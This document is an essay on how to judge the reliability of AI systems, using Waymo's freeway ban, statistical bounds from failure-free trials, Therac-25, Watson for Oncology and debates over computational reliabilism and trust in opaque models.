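On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's autonomous cars from its freeways. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that three of them had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 six days earlier. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports repeated incidents of this kind and describes a video of a car trying to pass a police traffic break. Waymo then paused freeway rides in every market.

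The ban is consistent with the safety record. Waymo had allowed freeway driving in only five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*), so the 271 million miles include a lot of driving on other roads. A count of injury crashes also leaves out cases where a car enters a closure without hurting anyone.

An average can almost completely hide a serious weakness. The table compares an invented fleet with human drivers who have 3.8 injury crashes per million miles in both settings.

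| Setting | Miles | Fleet's injury crashes per million miles | Compared with humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary roads | 99 million | 0.60 | 84% fewer |
| Near roadworks | 1 million | 6.00 | 58% more |
| All driving | 100 million | 0.65 | 83% fewer |

Philosophers have proposed several ways to choose the right description of a process. Some appeal to common sense, since most people would say that Smith used vision. This doesn't help much with a car, because the natural description, "driving", doesn't distinguish roadworks from ordinary roads. James Beebe's more useful proposal is to keep dividing the cases until no further division changes the success rate. Roadworks would then count separately, but the colour of the car would not. Critics reply that this can end with every success in one class and every failure in another, which would make reliability the same as truth.

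Grote and colleagues describe a related proposal by Stefan Buijsman, who measures reliability over cases similar to the one in question. The range of cases must be wide enough to show that a correct output was not an accident.

Anyone deciding whether to use a system can judge its record over the range of conditions their decision covers. A passenger crossing a city needs the record for city streets, while a regulator who licenses freeway driving needs the record for freeways, including closures. So the passenger may be justified in relying on the car and the regulator in restricting it. The regulator would also need to know how many closures the cars had handled correctly. If three cars with the same software fail at the same closure, that may well count as one failure rather than three.

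### How little a clean record proves

Narrow ranges contain fewer past cases, so a system may have no recorded failures in them simply because it has had few opportunities to fail. Suppose it fails with probability p on each trial, and that the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5 per cent:

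(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.00. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |

A system that fails once in every 100 uses would get through 300 trials without a failure about one time in twenty. A system that passes all 300 may fail far less often than once in 100 uses, but those trials alone can't show that it does. To show that a system fails less than once in a million uses, testers would need 3 million trials without a failure. Similarly, to show that a fleet causes fewer than one death per 100 million miles, it would have to drive 300 million miles without a death, which is more than the total distance in Waymo's analysis.

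The formula also holds only if the trials are independent, they come from the same population as future cases, and the system stays the same. If 300 trials consist of ten scans from each of 30 patients, and the system gets either all or none of a patient's scans right, there are only 30 independent trials and the bound is about 10 per cent. A software update may make a system better or worse, so trials of the old version may be poor evidence of how the new one performs.

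How much a rare failure matters depends on its consequences. Durán cites Humphreys' point that a system's errors can be too few to affect its statistics but still serious. One failure in 10,000 may be acceptable for film recommendations but not for radiation doses.

For this reason, Durán's other indicators can be more informative than a clean record. He describes Therac-25, a radiation-therapy machine whose software faults led to overdoses. Its developers had not tested it enough, its error messages were cryptic, and it had no backup safety mechanism. An inspector could have found these weaknesses before any overdose, no matter how many treatments had gone well.

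A backup can also reduce the testing needed. If the software and a separate cut-out each fail at most once in 1,000 treatments, and their failures are unrelated, they will fail together at most once in a million. Engineers could then test each part about 3,000 times instead of testing the whole machine 3 million times. But they need some understanding of the machine to know that the failures are unrelated. Two opaque networks trained on similar data may well fail on the same cases, so one would be a poor backup for the other.

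### When the setting changes

A long record can lose its value when the setting changes. Durán describes IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, as successful in the United States, although he notes reports that many of the claims about it were exaggerated. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its recommendations matched or came close to those of local doctors. The American record was not enough to justify relying on the system in those countries, even though disagreement with doctors does not prove that a recommendation is wrong.

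A model's track record can stop being a good guide once people act on its predictions. Durán discusses a network that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as low-risk. This was statistically accurate, probably because doctors already gave such patients more intensive care. If a hospital used the ratings to send these patients home, they would lose the care that had made the predictions accurate.

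Grote and colleagues raise a broader objection to computational reliabilism, which relies partly on expert judgement and a field's established standards. New models can disrupt those standards. Judges, for example, disagree about how much weight to give an algorithm's estimate of how likely a defendant is to reoffend. If nobody yet knows how to use such estimates properly, expert practice can't show that they are being used properly.

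Durán would reply that the indicators are provisional. Researchers can replace them, and a system that keeps failing no longer counts as reliable. This works well for weather forecasts, where errors soon become obvious, but less well when outcomes take years to appear or when the decision prevents anyone from observing them. A court that keeps a defendant in prison because of a high risk score will never learn whether that person would have reoffended if released.

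### Reliable enough to act on?

*Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* argues that people generally adopt reliabilism about machine learning without saying so, and that it isn't enough when using a model requires moral justification. Suppose a model flags 10,000 benefit claims as fraudulent, and 98 per cent of them are. An official may be justified in believing that any one of these claims is fraudulent. But 200 of the claimants are honest, and the model's accuracy doesn't settle whether the official may stop payments without hearing from the claimants first.

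The paper's solution is a "moral wrapper" of human processes around the model's outputs. For benefit claims, this could include a review by a person, an explanation to the claimant and a right of appeal. A reliabilist can accept this, because reliabilism is a theory of justified belief, not justified action. The objection is strongest against organisations that justify deploying a model solely by its good test score.

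The human part of the process needs testing too. An official who approves every flag corrects none of the model's errors, and one who overrules the model at random adds new ones. Grote and colleagues make a similar point about medicine, where the important question is whether doctors make more reliable decisions with a model than without it. Standard tests of the model alone can't answer this. Ideally, researchers would run randomised trials, although these are harder to design for models than for drugs.

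### Instruments and experts

People often justify relying on something they don't understand by comparing it with a scientific instrument. Durán compares models with microscopes, whose reliability depends on the laws of optics, the skill of the observer and a scientific community that can judge the observations. Grote and colleagues report an objection by Eamon Duede, who argues that we can assess such instruments because they follow procedures based on theory. A neural network's procedure is hidden from us. Skilled users and a critical community can still support its reliability, but no theory supports it as optics supports a microscope's.

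Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, adds that science depends on trust between people. A biologist who can't check a colleague's statistics trusts the colleague to work honestly and carefully. This trust differs from mere reliance, because she would feel betrayed if the colleague faked data but only disappointed if a thermometer broke. When scientists use an instrument they don't understand, they trust its designers, who understand it and can take responsibility for it.

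Koskinen argues that essentially opaque models break these networks of trust, because nobody understands them well enough to take full responsibility. She describes a printed patch of colours that made image classifiers label almost any scene containing it "toaster", and it was not entirely clear why. She accepts that an earlier version of computational reliabilism describes how scientists use opaque systems, but objects that it doesn't address responsibility.

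People can arguably take responsibility for a model without fully understanding it, but only for the choices they make, not for trade-offs in the model that nobody knows about. Developers can answer for how they tested a classifier and whether they reported its failures, and a laboratory can answer for using it only on suitable images. Doctors similarly accept responsibility for prescribing drugs whose mechanisms nobody fully understands. But a classifier might miss one kind of tumour more often than another without anyone having chosen that trade-off.

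A chat assistant seems more like an expert witness than a microscope, because it answers questions in words. Experts are partly opaque too, since they can't fully describe how they reach their judgements. But an expert usually has a professional reputation to protect and can be held responsible for a careless answer. If Mancoridis and colleagues are right about potemkin understanding, exams are also better evidence about people than about language models.

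| | Microscope | Human expert | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main grounds for relying on it | Optical theory and calibration | Training, record and peers' judgement | Test results and record |
| Can anyone explain how it reached a result? | Usually | In part | In part, and the explanation may be wrong |
| Who can answer for an error? | Its maker or user | The expert | Its developer or user, though neither fully understands it |

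Testimony also depends on where the speaker got the information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Sanford Goldberg's case of a listener who believes a speaker whose own belief was not quite justified. However carefully the listener judges what the speaker says, the listener's belief is unjustified because the speaker's was. A language model can pass on the same weakness when it repeats a claim from a poor website. If the model names the website, the user can judge the claim's source directly instead of relying on the model's track record.
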